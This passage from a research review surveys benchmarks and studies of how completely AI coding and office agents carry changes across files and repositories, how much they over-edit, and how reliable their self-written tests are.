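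Retinraj then gave the models a list of all available records and their field names while they recorded the dependencies. On 60 new plans, GPT-6.1 Sol got every plan right, but GPT-6 Luna was correct only 84.8% of the time. Including the cost of building the record, the improved method was only 4.0% cheaper than full rechecking for Sol and 1.4% cheaper for Luna. For a record this small, it makes more sense to recheck every decision.

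The near-perfect scores may not carry over to correcting stale sentences in a manuscript, because the plans had explicit rules, only one right answer for each decision, and facts short enough to supply in full. When a model recomputes everything, it also doesn't have to notice which decisions a change affects. A company with 10,000 documents would find it harder to have a model rewrite all of them after each edit.

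### Linked office files

Office files combine prose with formulas, charts and formatting, and one change may require updates to several files. Wu and Wu's benchmark, OfficeEditBench, contains 170 tasks in spreadsheets, presentations and documents. An output passes only if the agent made every required update and preserved all the protected content that the benchmark checks.

One medium task corrects California's electricity total for January 2024 from 20,705,477 to 20,075,477 megawatt-hours. The agent has to update a workbook, a chart in a presentation and the conclusions drawn from them, without changing the original source records or the figures for other states and months. All three commercial agents in the test passed. The table gives their results as of 26 September 2026, when the records for Codex listed GPT-6 Sol as the model.

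| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, one file | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Medium, some with linked files | 37 of 70 | 35 of 70 | 44 of 70 |
| Hard, three linked files | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Each hard task includes a spreadsheet of up to 220,000 rows, a presentation of up to 142 slides and a document of up to 104 pages. The agent also has to read two or three evidence files to determine which changes someone has approved. In some tasks the approval covers only part of a request or changes late in the process, and in eight tasks the agent has to ask a question before editing.

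The agents usually returned files that opened, but none passed every check on required updates in any hard task. Their average scores ranged from 35 to 44 out of 100 for these updates and from 73 to 83 for preserving other content, so strict rules about protected content don't fully explain the failures.

WorkBuddy also made both kinds of error on the medium tasks. It failed 33 of them, 11 only on checks of required updates, 8 only on checks of protected content, and 14 on both. These failures include the late flight still marked "on time" under the new rule and the spreadsheet that reportedly lost its AVERAGE formula. The spreadsheet passed the numerical checks, so a test that compared only the displayed numbers would have accepted it.

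### Strict scores and partial credit

A strict score treats an output with a minor fault the same as a useless one. Codex made the requested change correctly in all 50 easy tasks, but failed eight of them because a hidden worksheet had become visible. In one hard task, WorkBuddy scored 90 out of 100 and had the approved figure in both the workbook and the chart, but failed because of a review note and changes to other content. A user might be able to repair any of these outputs in a few minutes.

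Partial scores show such differences, but they do not reliably measure harm. In the hard tasks that require no questions, preserving other content is worth 20% of the score, so an agent that returned the original files unchanged would get 20 out of 100. WorkBuddy scored 77 in the task where it replaced the formula with a constant and 0 in the task where it dropped the condition about a compliant invoice. The scores depend on which checks the researchers wrote and how much weight they gave each one.

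Wu and Wu have not tested the benchmark's verdicts against human judgement, and some of its checks reject correct work. In one medium-difficulty task, the benchmark rejected Codex's chart because it used the exact value, 20.075477 million megawatt-hours, while the reference answer used the rounded value, 20.0755. If a presentation fails the structure check, the benchmark also records failures for its content without properly testing it. This probably explains why Doubao passed only 1 of the 20 easy presentation tasks, so the content may have been better than the score suggests.

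The results also don't rank the three agents fairly. Some include retries, it is unclear from the records whether the agents had equal time or resources, and the researchers could not confirm that the answers were hidden from every agent. The hard tasks reuse four sets of source material, so one problem could affect many tasks. For example, all 49 of Codex's valid outputs for hard tasks failed the check on protected document text. Codex may have made unwanted changes every time, or the check may be too strict.

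The low scores for required updates make it unlikely that over-strict checks explain all 150 failures on the hard tasks, but nobody knows how many of the outputs a manager would accept. Wu and Wu have proposed but not yet carried out a study in which two qualified reviewers would judge 72 outputs from all three difficulty levels, without seeing the automatic verdicts or, where possible, which product made each file.

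## How completely coding agents carry a change across files and repositories

Researchers can run edited code to see whether it works, whereas deciding if a manager would accept an edited presentation is partly a matter of judgement. In these experiments, the best coding agents repair most bugs that need edits in several places, as long as failing tests show them what is still wrong. Agents are much less reliable when a change spans several repositories (stores that each hold one project's files and their history) and nothing shows them which updates they have missed.

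### Working through a queue of affected code

Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues (2023), in *CodePlan*, presented an early system for carrying a change through a whole repository. An ordinary program uses a dependency graph to decide which code needs attention, and a language model makes the edits. CodePlan works in six steps:

1. It puts the first edits, which a person specifies, in a queue.
2. It takes one item from the queue. It gives the model the code to edit, some related code, and the earlier edits that led to this one.
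3. The model returns new code or replies that no change is needed.
4. CodePlan compares the old and new code to classify the change, and updates the dependency graph.
5. It uses the type of change to decide which arrows in the graph to follow, and adds the code it finds to the queue.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the queue is empty. It then runs a compiler or a similar checker, and any errors become the first items in a new queue.

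CodePlan classifies each change to keep its queue short. If an edit changes the inputs a function takes or the type of result it returns, CodePlan queues every caller. If the edit changes only the function's body, CodePlan queues the callers only when the edit could affect something they use.

Suppose a programmer makes get_retention return hours instead of days. CodePlan queues delete_old_logs, and the model adds a line there that converts the hours back to days. That edit affects nothing outside delete_old_logs, so CodePlan never queues nightly_job. A compiler would not have caught the change in units, because get_retention returns a whole number before and after it.

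Bairi and colleagues tested CodePlan with GPT-4 on three C# and three Python repositories. For comparison, they gave the same model the same kind of background information and had it fix whatever errors the compiler or type checker reported. Five of the six repositories passed their validity checks after CodePlan's edits, and none passed after edits by the error-fixing methods. In one C# repository, 151 blocks of code needed edits. CodePlan edited exactly those blocks, while the error-fixing method missed 69 of them and edited 13 others unnecessarily.

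One of the Python cases shows why fixing reported errors is not enough. A programmer changed a function so that it expected its callers to also include a service's address in the data they passed. The type checker reported no errors, so the error-fixing method stopped after the first edit. CodePlan queued the callers and made all ten of the developers' other edits.

Six repositories are a small sample, and CodePlan's graph has familiar gaps, including configuration files and many connections that exist only while a program runs. As with JRipples, wrongly deciding that one piece of code needs no change can also leave everything reached through it unchecked.

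### Repairs that need several edits

General-purpose agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code choose each step based on the previous result instead of following a fixed queue. They search the files, read some of them, make edits, compile the program and run tests. This lets them update a configuration file or a help page as easily as a function. But an agent has no list of affected code unless it makes one, and the low scores for predicting the effects of code changes suggest such a list would often be incomplete.

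In *Beyond Accuracy*, Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested four agents on 404 real bugs that developers had fixed by editing at least two separate places. Most of the tests took place in late 2025.

| Agent and model | Edited every file in the developers' fix | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 75.2% | 87.4% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.3% | 43.1% |
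| Qwen Code, Qwen3 Coder Flash | 40.3% | 27.0% |

The two best agents passed the tests more often than they edited all the same files as the developers, partly because a bug can have more than one good fix. For one bug, the developers reorganized three files, while Claude Code added a check to one of them.

The high scores come from favourable conditions. In 266 of the 404 bugs, all the edits belonged in a single file. For the 372 Java bugs, the agents could also run the failing tests without limit, so a missed update usually produced an obvious error. Claude Code repaired every bug whose edits were close together in one method or class, but only 13 of the 15 bugs with the most scattered edits. Codex repaired 92.3% of the first group and 11 of the 15 in the second.

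There were 12 bugs that none of the agents could repair. One of these, in a Java library for handling data, needed 26 edits in 16 files. Much of the work was repetitive because the developers had replaced the same way of reading error messages in many places. Claude Code edited three of the 16 files. Codex edited two of them, along with two files that did not need changes. Gemini CLI made 51 edits in a single file, and Qwen Code used its tools 86 times without producing a valid fix. Nashid and colleagues suggest that an agent should first search for every place that needs the same change, then check each one off as it edits.

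Another unrepaired bug needed edits in three files. Claude Code and Codex each edited two of them and fixed most of the original test failures, but two other tests began to fail. The edited files now stored certain names in a new form, while the third file was still written for the old one. The new failures pointed to the missing update because they came from a part of the program that neither agent had edited. Without those tests, the mismatch would have stayed hidden.

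### Changes that span several repositories

Large software products often keep their parts in separate repositories, so one new feature or bug fix can require edits in several. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns 120 real changes of this kind into tasks for coding agents, half of them bug fixes and half new features. Of these tasks, 107 require changes to two repositories and 13 require changes to three. The agent can also see up to 20 related repositories that need no changes, so it has to work out which ones to edit.

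In 96 tasks, one repository relied on something another provided, such as data that one program sends and another has to read. In the other 24, each repository needed its own version of the same behaviour. Sentry, which makes software for tracking errors in programs, has separate libraries for Go, Python, Ruby and other programming languages. A new rule for all its customers may therefore need several implementations, even though none of the libraries uses another.

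The researchers scored each task with tests that the agents could not see. New-behaviour tests fail on the original code and pass after the developers' change, while regression tests check that existing features still work. A task counts as solved only if every repository that needed a change passes all its tests. Many of the developers' tests required particular error messages or internal names that the task did not specify, so the researchers revised the tests for 88 tasks to accept other correct solutions.

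They tried seven combinations of agent and model. The last three columns of the table divide each combination's failures by type.

| Agent and model | Tasks solved | Scope not identified | Recognized work not delivered | Edited but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.5% | 37.7% | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Claude Code, Qwen 3.8 Max | 37.5% | 21.3% | 5.3% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 35.0% | 25.6% | 6.4% | 67.9% |
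| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.5% | 30.9% | 1.2% | 67.9% |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.7% | 30.7% | 8.0% | 61.4% |
| Claude Code, GLM 5.3 | 20.0% | 30.2% | 9.4% | 60.4% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.8% | 37.4% | 52.3% | 10.3% |

The software around the model affects how many tasks it solves. GPT-5.6 Sol solved ten percentage points more of the tasks in Codex than in Claude Code.

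Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol failed 69 tasks. In 48 of them, at least one repository passed all its new-behaviour tests while another did not. A developer who looked only at the finished repository would have had no reason to think the task was incomplete. Codex fully completed about the same share of individual repositories whether a task required changes to two (63.1%) or three (66.7%). But it solved 43.0% of the two-repository tasks and 38.5% of the three-repository ones, since each additional repository is another chance to fail. The 38.5% figure is based on only 13 tasks.

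### Three ways to leave a task unfinished

Two of the researchers independently sorted the failures by examining the final edits and, where necessary, the record of the agent's actions. They agreed on 91.2% of the cases.

An agent fails to identify the scope of a task when it does not realize that the task includes a particular repository or some other necessary change. One task asked for the same rule in Sentry's Go, Python and Ruby libraries. Codex decided that its target was the Go library, and later read some of the Python code only as a reference. The Go library passed all 14 of its tests for the new behaviour, while the Python and Ruby libraries passed none of their 35.

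In other cases, an agent recognizes what needs to be done but doesn't do it. In a task involving the Godot game engine, Codex correctly reported that the fault was in code that called another library. It then added a new function to that library but never changed the code that should have called it. This failure was rare except with Gemini, which mostly kept investigating or planning without starting the requested change. In one task, Gemini planned the changes to both repositories, then read and searched files 113 times without making either.

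In the remaining failures, the agent made substantial edits to every repository that needed them, but the result still failed a test. Some of the edits were wrong. For example, one agent added a setting that was supposed to accept a whole number or no value, but one of the three repositories rejected the setting when it had no value.

Others in this group were updates that the agent missed in a repository it had already edited. In another Sentry task, Codex corrected how two parts of the Python library passed on tracking information but overlooked a third part that still overwrote it. The "scope not identified" column therefore understates how often agents miss required updates, and checking that the agent edited every relevant repository would not catch every missed update.

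*CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of 171 tasks, leaves the agent less to work out because each request describes the required behaviour across the repositories. The researchers also confirmed that each repository's edits were necessary. For a task with repositories A and B, they tested the original code, the code with the developers' edits to A alone, with those to B alone, and with both. They kept the task only if the first three versions failed and the fourth passed.

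The best of five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 58.5% of these tasks. Inconsistencies between repositories were the most common type of failure, at 44.2%. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to change only one of the two repositories, it succeeded 64.5% of the time. Having to get both repositories right lowered its score by only about six points, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies within each repository. None of the five models was the strongest available in November 2026, so the best agents may do better.

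### One run for everything or one for each repository

An agent that misses a repository might do better if it had to work on each one separately. Wang and colleagues tested this with Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol on 89 of their tasks, giving the same request in two conditions. In the joint condition, one run could see and edit all the repositories. In the separate condition, each repository that needed a change had its own run, which could not see the other repositories.

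| | One joint run | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes solved, out of 29 | 10 | 13 |
| Features solved, out of 60 | 26 | 19 |
| All tasks solved, out of 89 | 36 | 32 |
| Average requests to the model per task | 94.7 | 296.6 |

The totals are close, but the two methods often succeeded on different tasks. The joint run alone solved twelve tasks, and the separate runs alone solved eight.

Separate runs often recover work that the joint run skipped. The joint runs left 73 repositories failing at least one test. Separate runs completed 12 of the 20 that the joint runs had not edited, but only five of the 53 that the joint runs had edited. The two groups of repositories came from different tasks, so the difference may partly reflect how hard those tasks were. In the Sentry task above, separate runs wrote the new rule correctly in all three libraries.

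In a joint run, an agent can use the code in one repository to make correct changes in another. In a task from Ansible, a tool for managing computers, one program had to read information that another had stored. In the joint run, the agent looked up the database table and field names in the program that stored the information. In the separate run, the agent could not see that program and guessed the names incorrectly. In another task, two repositories had to behave identically, and the agent in the joint run compared them and corrected a difference.

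These results suggest starting with a joint run, then giving each repository it left untouched a separate run with access to the others. Wang and colleagues did not test this combination. It would also need a way to tell which untouched repositories were part of the task, because in the experiment the researchers had already chosen the repositories for the separate runs.

### Tests that share the agent's mistake

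Agents usually write and run tests before they finish, but an agent that misunderstands a request can build the same misunderstanding into its tests. Codex did this in a task involving Sentry and Symbolicator, a service that helps make Sentry's error reports readable. Sentry had to describe an error to Symbolicator in two labelled parts, the type of error and, optionally, the module it came from. Codex used a single piece of text instead, in both its code and its tests.

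Codex made the same mistake in the sender and the receiver, so the two repositories were consistent with each other but not with the request. Comparing them would not have revealed the error. All 18 tests in Codex's local run for Symbolicator passed, but one of the tests Codex had added supplied a piece of text directly, and another part of the test code left the new field at its default value. When the researchers' tests sent the description in the required form, Symbolicator rejected it and passed only one of its six tests of the new behaviour.

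Other experiments show a model's own tests can be weak evidence that its code is right. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from a specification alone and then ran the suites on finished programs. Depending on the model, only 30.1% to 55.9% of the suites accepted a correct program written by people. The suites rejected 13.0% to 83.5% of incorrect programs, but this range is a rough estimate based on only 7 to 20 repositories per model.

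*FeatureArc* (2026), in which agents extend a program in stages, compared the results of agents' own tests with those of hidden tests. When an agent's last test run passed, its work passed the hidden tests for the new features only 52.7% of the time. The researchers also compared runs that had reached the same stage of the same task but differed in whether the agent's own tests passed. In these runs, the work passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time if the agent's last test run had passed, and 47.9% of the time if it had failed. The agent's own result was therefore a weak indicator of whether the work was finished.

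Repeated testing and fixing does not necessarily help. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes tests along with the code and revises both until the tests pass. In most of its failures, the code passed the system's own tests but failed tests that the researchers had held back. Repeated testing will not reveal that a required behaviour is missing if no test covers it.

A strong agent with precise instructions may avoid the shared mistake and still leave gaps in its tests. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), every program the agent wrote passed the hidden tests. One program, a document service, correctly tied certain markers to the user who had requested them, but the agent had written no test for this. When the researchers deliberately tied the markers to the login session instead, all the agent's tests still passed, although a separate verifier caught the fault. A later edit could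 break the same behaviour without failing any of the agent's tests.

To catch a mistake that an agent has made in both the code and its tests, a test's expected result has to come from somewhere other than the agent's reading of the request. For Symbolicator, a real message in the required format would have been enough. For the company's log setting, someone could place a 31-day-old log on a test server and check that the nightly job deletes it. This would catch an agent that had confused days with hours in both places.

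### Risk flags and observed damage

Another safeguard is to check for edits that could cause problems elsewhere, such as a change to a function that other files use. Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), in *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, automated this check for refactorings, which are edits meant to improve code's structure without changing what it does. Five models each rewrote 150 Java files twice, once with a single prompt and once through a multi-step process, producing 1,455 complete rewrites. The instructions listed the functions that other files used and told the models to preserve them.

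| Result | Number of rewrites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,365 of 1,455 | 93.8% |
| Possible change in behaviour, judged from patterns in the code | 290 of 1,455 | 19.9% |
| At least one apparently broken caller | 106 of 1,455 | 7.3% |
| Failed a relevant test | 5 of 65 | 7.7% |

The flag is far more common than the other results because it marks changes that could matter, whether or not they break anything. A rewrite gets it if, for example, a function that other files use appears to have changed, or if the file's dependencies have changed by five or more. A rewrite that starts using two more classes from the same project can add six dependencies without breaking a caller: two imports, two type dependencies and two files in the list of files it relies on.

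Among the 864 rewrites with detailed records, raising the cutoff from five to 20 reduced the share flagged only from 93.8% to 82.6%, because most of the rewrites also triggered other rules. The most common other trigger was an apparent change to a function that other files use, which the check recorded for 69.1% of the 864. The check compares functions by matching text patterns, so it can mistake a harmless difference in wording for a real change.

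Every rewrite with an apparently broken caller counts as high risk, so all 106 are among the 1,365 flagged rewrites, but they make up only about 8% of that total. Of the 60 rewrites that passed their tests, 50 had been flagged.

These results do not show that the other flagged rewrites are safe, so the true rate of damage is unknown. The researchers did not compile any of them, and the check for broken callers can miss calls made through reflection. Only 65 rewrites had conclusive test results, all from the multi-step process, and those tests may not cover everything that changed.

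The flag is best understood as an estimated impact set, a list of places where something might be wrong. Compiling the program and running its tests can show whether something is wrong. A team could use the flags to decide which rewrites to test first, but that saves little work when 94% of the rewrites are flagged.

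## Edits that change more than they should

An agent that makes every required update can still damage content that should have stayed the same. Office agents often did this in Wu and Wu's tests, and *DocOps* found that agents performed worse when they had to preserve a document's original structure. The damage can build up when people give an AI system one edit after another and rarely check the results. In one test of this, the best models of early 2026 lost about a quarter of the content after 20 edits.

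Coding agents also have a reputation for rewriting too much. Their patches (sets of code changes) are about twice as long as developers', but most of the extra lines are tests and documentation. Whether agents write more unneeded code than developers depends on how researchers decide what was needed.

### Measuring damage by reversing each edit

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, present DELEGATE-52, a benchmark with 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Checking a complex edit normally requires an expert to prepare a correct answer. The researchers avoided this by pairing each edit with its inverse. One of the accounting tasks works like this:

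1. The model receives an organization's ledger and splits it into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, the model merges those files into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original ledger.

An editor that makes no errors returns the original, so any loss must come from one of the two edits. In the main experiment, each model made ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits, starting each trip from the documents the previous one produced.

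The comparison program for each field ignores differences that do not affect the meaning. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does. Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of a recipe's score, and tips count for 20%.

A model that ignored both instructions would return the original and score 100%, so the researchers checked separately that the models were attempting the edits. The score also doesn't distinguish mistakes in the requested change from damage to unrelated content, so it measures more than over-editing.

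All 19 models lost content, with an average loss of 50% after 20 edits. The three best lost about 25% on average. The table shows how much of the original content remained.

| Model and conditions | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.4, without distractor files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.4, with tools | 89.2% | 68.3% |
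| GPT-5.4, documents of 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.4, documents of 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

(The last two rows come from a separate experiment on document size.)

Distractor files are documents on the same topic that the model does not need for the edit. Removing them made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's score after two edits but raised it by about six percentage points after 20. Each additional 1,000 tokens of document size lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. A test with only a few edits can therefore understate both problems.

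All four GPT models that the researchers tested did worse, by an average of six points, when they had tools for reading files, writing files and running code. These tools could let a model search and replace text instead of writing out the whole document again, but the models often wrote files out again anyway. They also had two to five times as much text to read when using the tools. The researchers used a basic set of tools, so a more specialized system might do better.

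The losses came mostly in large drops rather than at a steady rate of about 1.4% per edit, which would add up to 25% after 20 edits. Round trips that each lost at least ten points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had included at least one such drop. A user who finds the first few edits perfect therefore has little assurance about the later ones. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are probably harder to notice.

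### How far the result applies

Python was the main exception. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved at least 98% of the content in Python files after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields, and no other model did better overall.

Microsoft's May 2026 clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, reports an average loss of under 1% for Python, compared with roughly 19% to 34% for strong models across all fields. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between edits, and notes that production systems can add checks and specialized tools. The benchmark did not measure whether the models completed their tasks or satisfied users.

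Many of the tasks involved reorganizing a whole document, and Laban and colleagues found that splitting, merging and classifying content was harder than making local changes. Someone who asks for one new sentence in the log policy should therefore expect less damage than these figures suggest. The GPT models improved from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, and the versions tested were 16 months apart. There appear to be no published scores for later models, but the best models of late 2026 probably preserve more.

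One possible safeguard is to restrict which lines the model can change. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system that limits each edit to a marked range of lines in a manuscript and accepts it only if the manuscript still compiles and passes a check of its evidence. In a test with 192 editing jobs and ready-made corrections, the system preserved the protected material every time. When a language model wrote the corrections instead, 84.9% of the accepted edits met a strict test of whether they had fixed the fault, so an edit that stays within its range can still be wrong.

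### Small bugs and large repairs

DELEGATE-52 tests whether code survives a series of transformations. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) instead tests whether an ordinary bug fix changes more than it has to, using bugs whose smallest repair is known. The researchers put one or two small errors into each of 400 correct Python functions and confirmed that the tests then failed. Undoing those errors never required changing more than two lines.

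In one case, changing a single line was enough to fix the code, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and several new processing steps. Both versions passed the same five tests, so the results don't favor the smaller repair.

The researchers measured the size of an edit by counting the names, operators and other code tokens that a model inserted, deleted or replaced. They divided this by the length of the longer version of the function to get a distance d, then subtracted the distance for the smallest repair:

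excess = d(faulty code, model's repair) − d(faulty code, smallest repair).

If a function has 100 tokens and the smallest repair replaces one, a model that replaces 20 has an excess of 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The actual average excess across 50 combinations of models and settings was 0.195, counting only repairs that passed the tests.

The researchers inspected 100 of the larger repairs. Of the clear cases, they judged 82% unnecessary and the rest valid alternative fixes. In a wider set of 530 large repairs, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the whole task again instead of correcting the error. About 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects, which could break other code that relies on them.

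Asking the models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, and the excess fell in all 50 combinations. The instruction also raised the share of repairs that passed the tests by 2.3 percentage points. Using a larger model or more reasoning did not reliably reduce over-editing.

The researchers also trained a small Qwen model to make smaller repairs. In supervised training, the model saw examples of the smallest repair. In preference training, it learned to favour the smallest of several working repairs over the largest. In reinforcement learning, it tried repairs and received −0.2 for a failure and 0.1 minus the excess for a success, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a failed one.

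| Training method | Fixed, familiar types of bug | Fixed, new types of bug | Excess, new types | General coding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Preference | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The original model scored 32.6% on the general coding test. After supervised training, the model could undo the kinds of errors it had seen, but it fixed fewer than half of the errors of new kinds and lost much of its general ability. Reinforcement learning led to small edits on new types of bug without this loss. It also roughly halved the excess editing on real Java bugs, but the small model fixed only about 7% of those bugs with or without this training.

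### Reverting each block of a patch

The smallest possible fix for a real bug is not known, so *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) tested whether each part of a patch was needed. The study examined 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot CLI agent with 18 models. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug reports and other issues from Python projects, and 932 were on DeepSWE, which has longer tasks in five programming languages.

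The researchers divided each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines. They then reverted one block and reran the task's tests. If a test failed, the block was needed.

In their example, a function that reads dates crashes when it receives empty text. An agent's patch has four blocks: the fix, an extra type check, a renamed variable and a debugging message. The test fails only when the fix is removed, so the other three blocks aren't needed.

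On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. This figure exaggerates the difference because it includes the agents' tests but not the developers', which the benchmark stores separately. The ratio was 1.09 without test files and 0.86 for code alone. Tests made up 61% of the agents' extra edits, and documentation made up 13%.

Many teams would welcome the additional tests. When the researchers put small bugs into the patched code, the agents' new tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. An agent's tests may be weak evidence that its own work is complete, but they can still catch later mistakes.

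On average, about 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers, and three, all Gemini Flash models, left more. On DeepSWE the figures were about 20% for agents and 21% for developers, and code made up most of the extra edits there.

The 11% average is low partly because many patches have only one code block, which is always needed. In patches with several code blocks, about a quarter of the blocks were unneeded, whether agents or developers wrote the patches.

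Most of this unneeded code affected how the program behaved. The researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that called the changed code with and without each unneeded block. For 89% of the blocks tested, the program behaved differently with the block than without it, for example because the block raised or hid an error for certain inputs. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that these blocks have no effect.

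The agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code blocks as part of the fix itself and only about 4% during debugging steps, so removing leftover debugging code would eliminate few of them. Agents that solved more tasks did not tend to write less unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34.

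These results are compatible with the large repairs Zhu and colleagues found. Developers' patches are not minimal either, so an agent can match them and still change more than necessary. Testing whole blocks can also hide over-editing. If all 60 of GPT-5.4's inserted lines were next to the corrected line, they would count as one needed block. Still, the ratio of 0.86 suggests the agents in the Microsoft study did not usually write more code than developers.

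### Why a second check reverses the comparison

The task's tests can miss code that matters, so Goel and colleagues added a check based on the developers' patch. They ran the scripts on the agent's full patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developers' patch. If the developers' patch behaved like the agent's full patch, they counted the block as needed even though no test required it. Otherwise, they still counted it as unneeded.

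| What makes a code block count as needed | Agents | Developers | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task test fails without it | 88.7% | 86.4% | +2.3 |
| A test fails, or it matches the developers' behaviour | 92.5% | 97.0% | −4.5 |
| A test fails, or it changes behaviour in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% | +0.8 |

Under the second definition, agents leave more unneeded code than developers. But this definition favours developers because it uses their own code as the standard. Any developer's block that changes behaviour meets that standard automatically, whereas an agent's block must change behaviour in the same way as the developers' code. The third definition treats both groups alike but is too lenient, since it counts every unrequested change in behaviour as needed.

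None of these comparisons reliably shows whether agents or developers over-edit more. The second check is more useful for describing what agents add. Of the agents' blocks that no test required, about 45% changed behaviour that the developers had left alone. Nobody had asked for those changes, though some may be improvements.

### Removing unneeded code afterwards

Goel and colleagues tried two ways to remove unnecessary changes without the tests used to grade benchmark tasks, since those tests are not available in everyday use. In a self-audit, a model justifies every block of its finished patch and removes those it cannot justify. A closely related model did the audit when the original was unavailable. In pruning, a program reverts one block at a time and leaves it out if the agent's own tests still pass. A more cautious version also requires the project's existing tests to pass.

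Precision and recall here compare the blocks that each method removed with those that were unneeded under the second definition above.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Patches that still passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

The self-audit rarely broke a patch but left about two-thirds of the unneeded code in place. Pruning found about two-thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed. The comparison is not exact, because pruning worked on only 2,495 patches, while the self-audit covered 6,345. Pruning did not work on most of the other patches because their runs contained no test command that the researchers could use by itself.

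Pruning's main failure was removing behaviour that no available test covered. Suppose an agent shortens a company's log retention and also corrects an automatic email that promises three months of logs. If no test checks the email, pruning undoes the correction, and the email again promises three months of logs. It may therefore be safer to use pruning only to list suspicious blocks for a person to inspect, though the study did not test this.

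The agent had already written most of the unneeded code by the time its tests first passed. When the researchers cut off each run at that point, the number of code blocks fell only from 7,419 to 7,269.

### When a reviewer enlarges the change

Review by a second AI agent can also lead to unneeded changes. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tested a system in which one agent writes code, a second reviews it, and a third criticizes the review. One task was to add a header_rows option to the part of the Astropy library that writes tables in a particular text format. Without review, the coding agent wrote a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests.

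In the run with review, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user called the read() function separately. The critic did not object that the question was outside the task. The main agent then added a new read() function and removed an existing setting, producing a 32-line patch that failed the tests. Qiu and Gill consider both changes unnecessary.

The question could have been relevant, since a program that writes tables with extra header rows may also need to read them. The failed test shows that the larger patch was wrong, but it doesn't show that the reviewer should have stayed silent. A reviewer who asked what else relies on 90 days of logs would also be speculating, but would find the audit procedure.

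Review helped more often than it hurt. The system solved 75.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with review and 71.6% without it, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens with review. In another case, the reviewed patch was about 20 lines long and passed, while the unreviewed patch was 45 lines long and failed. The researchers suggest adding a critic that checks scope, but they did not test one or measure how often review enlarges a patch.

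### Changing less and missing more

An instruction to change as little as possible could make an agent leave the customer FAQ unchanged when the log policy changes. A strict limit on where the agent may write, as in *PatchWrite*, would have the same effect if it allowed edits only to the policy. Both measures protect the invoice terms, but they could also prevent required updates.

None of these studies measures that trade-off directly. Zhu and colleagues found that the instruction to preserve code slightly improved the pass rate, but every repair was inside one short function, with no callers, documents or other files to update. They list changes across several files as future work.

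Goel and colleagues planned to test similar instructions on whole repositories but did not run the experiment. They cite work by Luo and colleagues in which instructions to make minimal changes barely helped at that scale. Goel and colleagues' own data also include only successful runs, which excludes any patch that failed because the agent missed an update. PDB, a benchmark by Chai and colleagues, comes closer because it measures both how precise the edits are and how many bugs a model fixes. However, the researchers inserted those bugs, so PDB does not test whether a model makes the updates that a requested change requires elsewhere.

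Indirect evidence suggests that caution can do harm. Pruning with both sets of tests broke about 11% of the patches. In Kikuta's test of linked records, requiring all five attempts to agree on a change also blocked many correct updates. To test this directly, researchers could give agents the same linked files with and without an instruction to change less, then count the missed updates and the damage to protected content.

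## Edits based on out-of-date or simultaneously changing files

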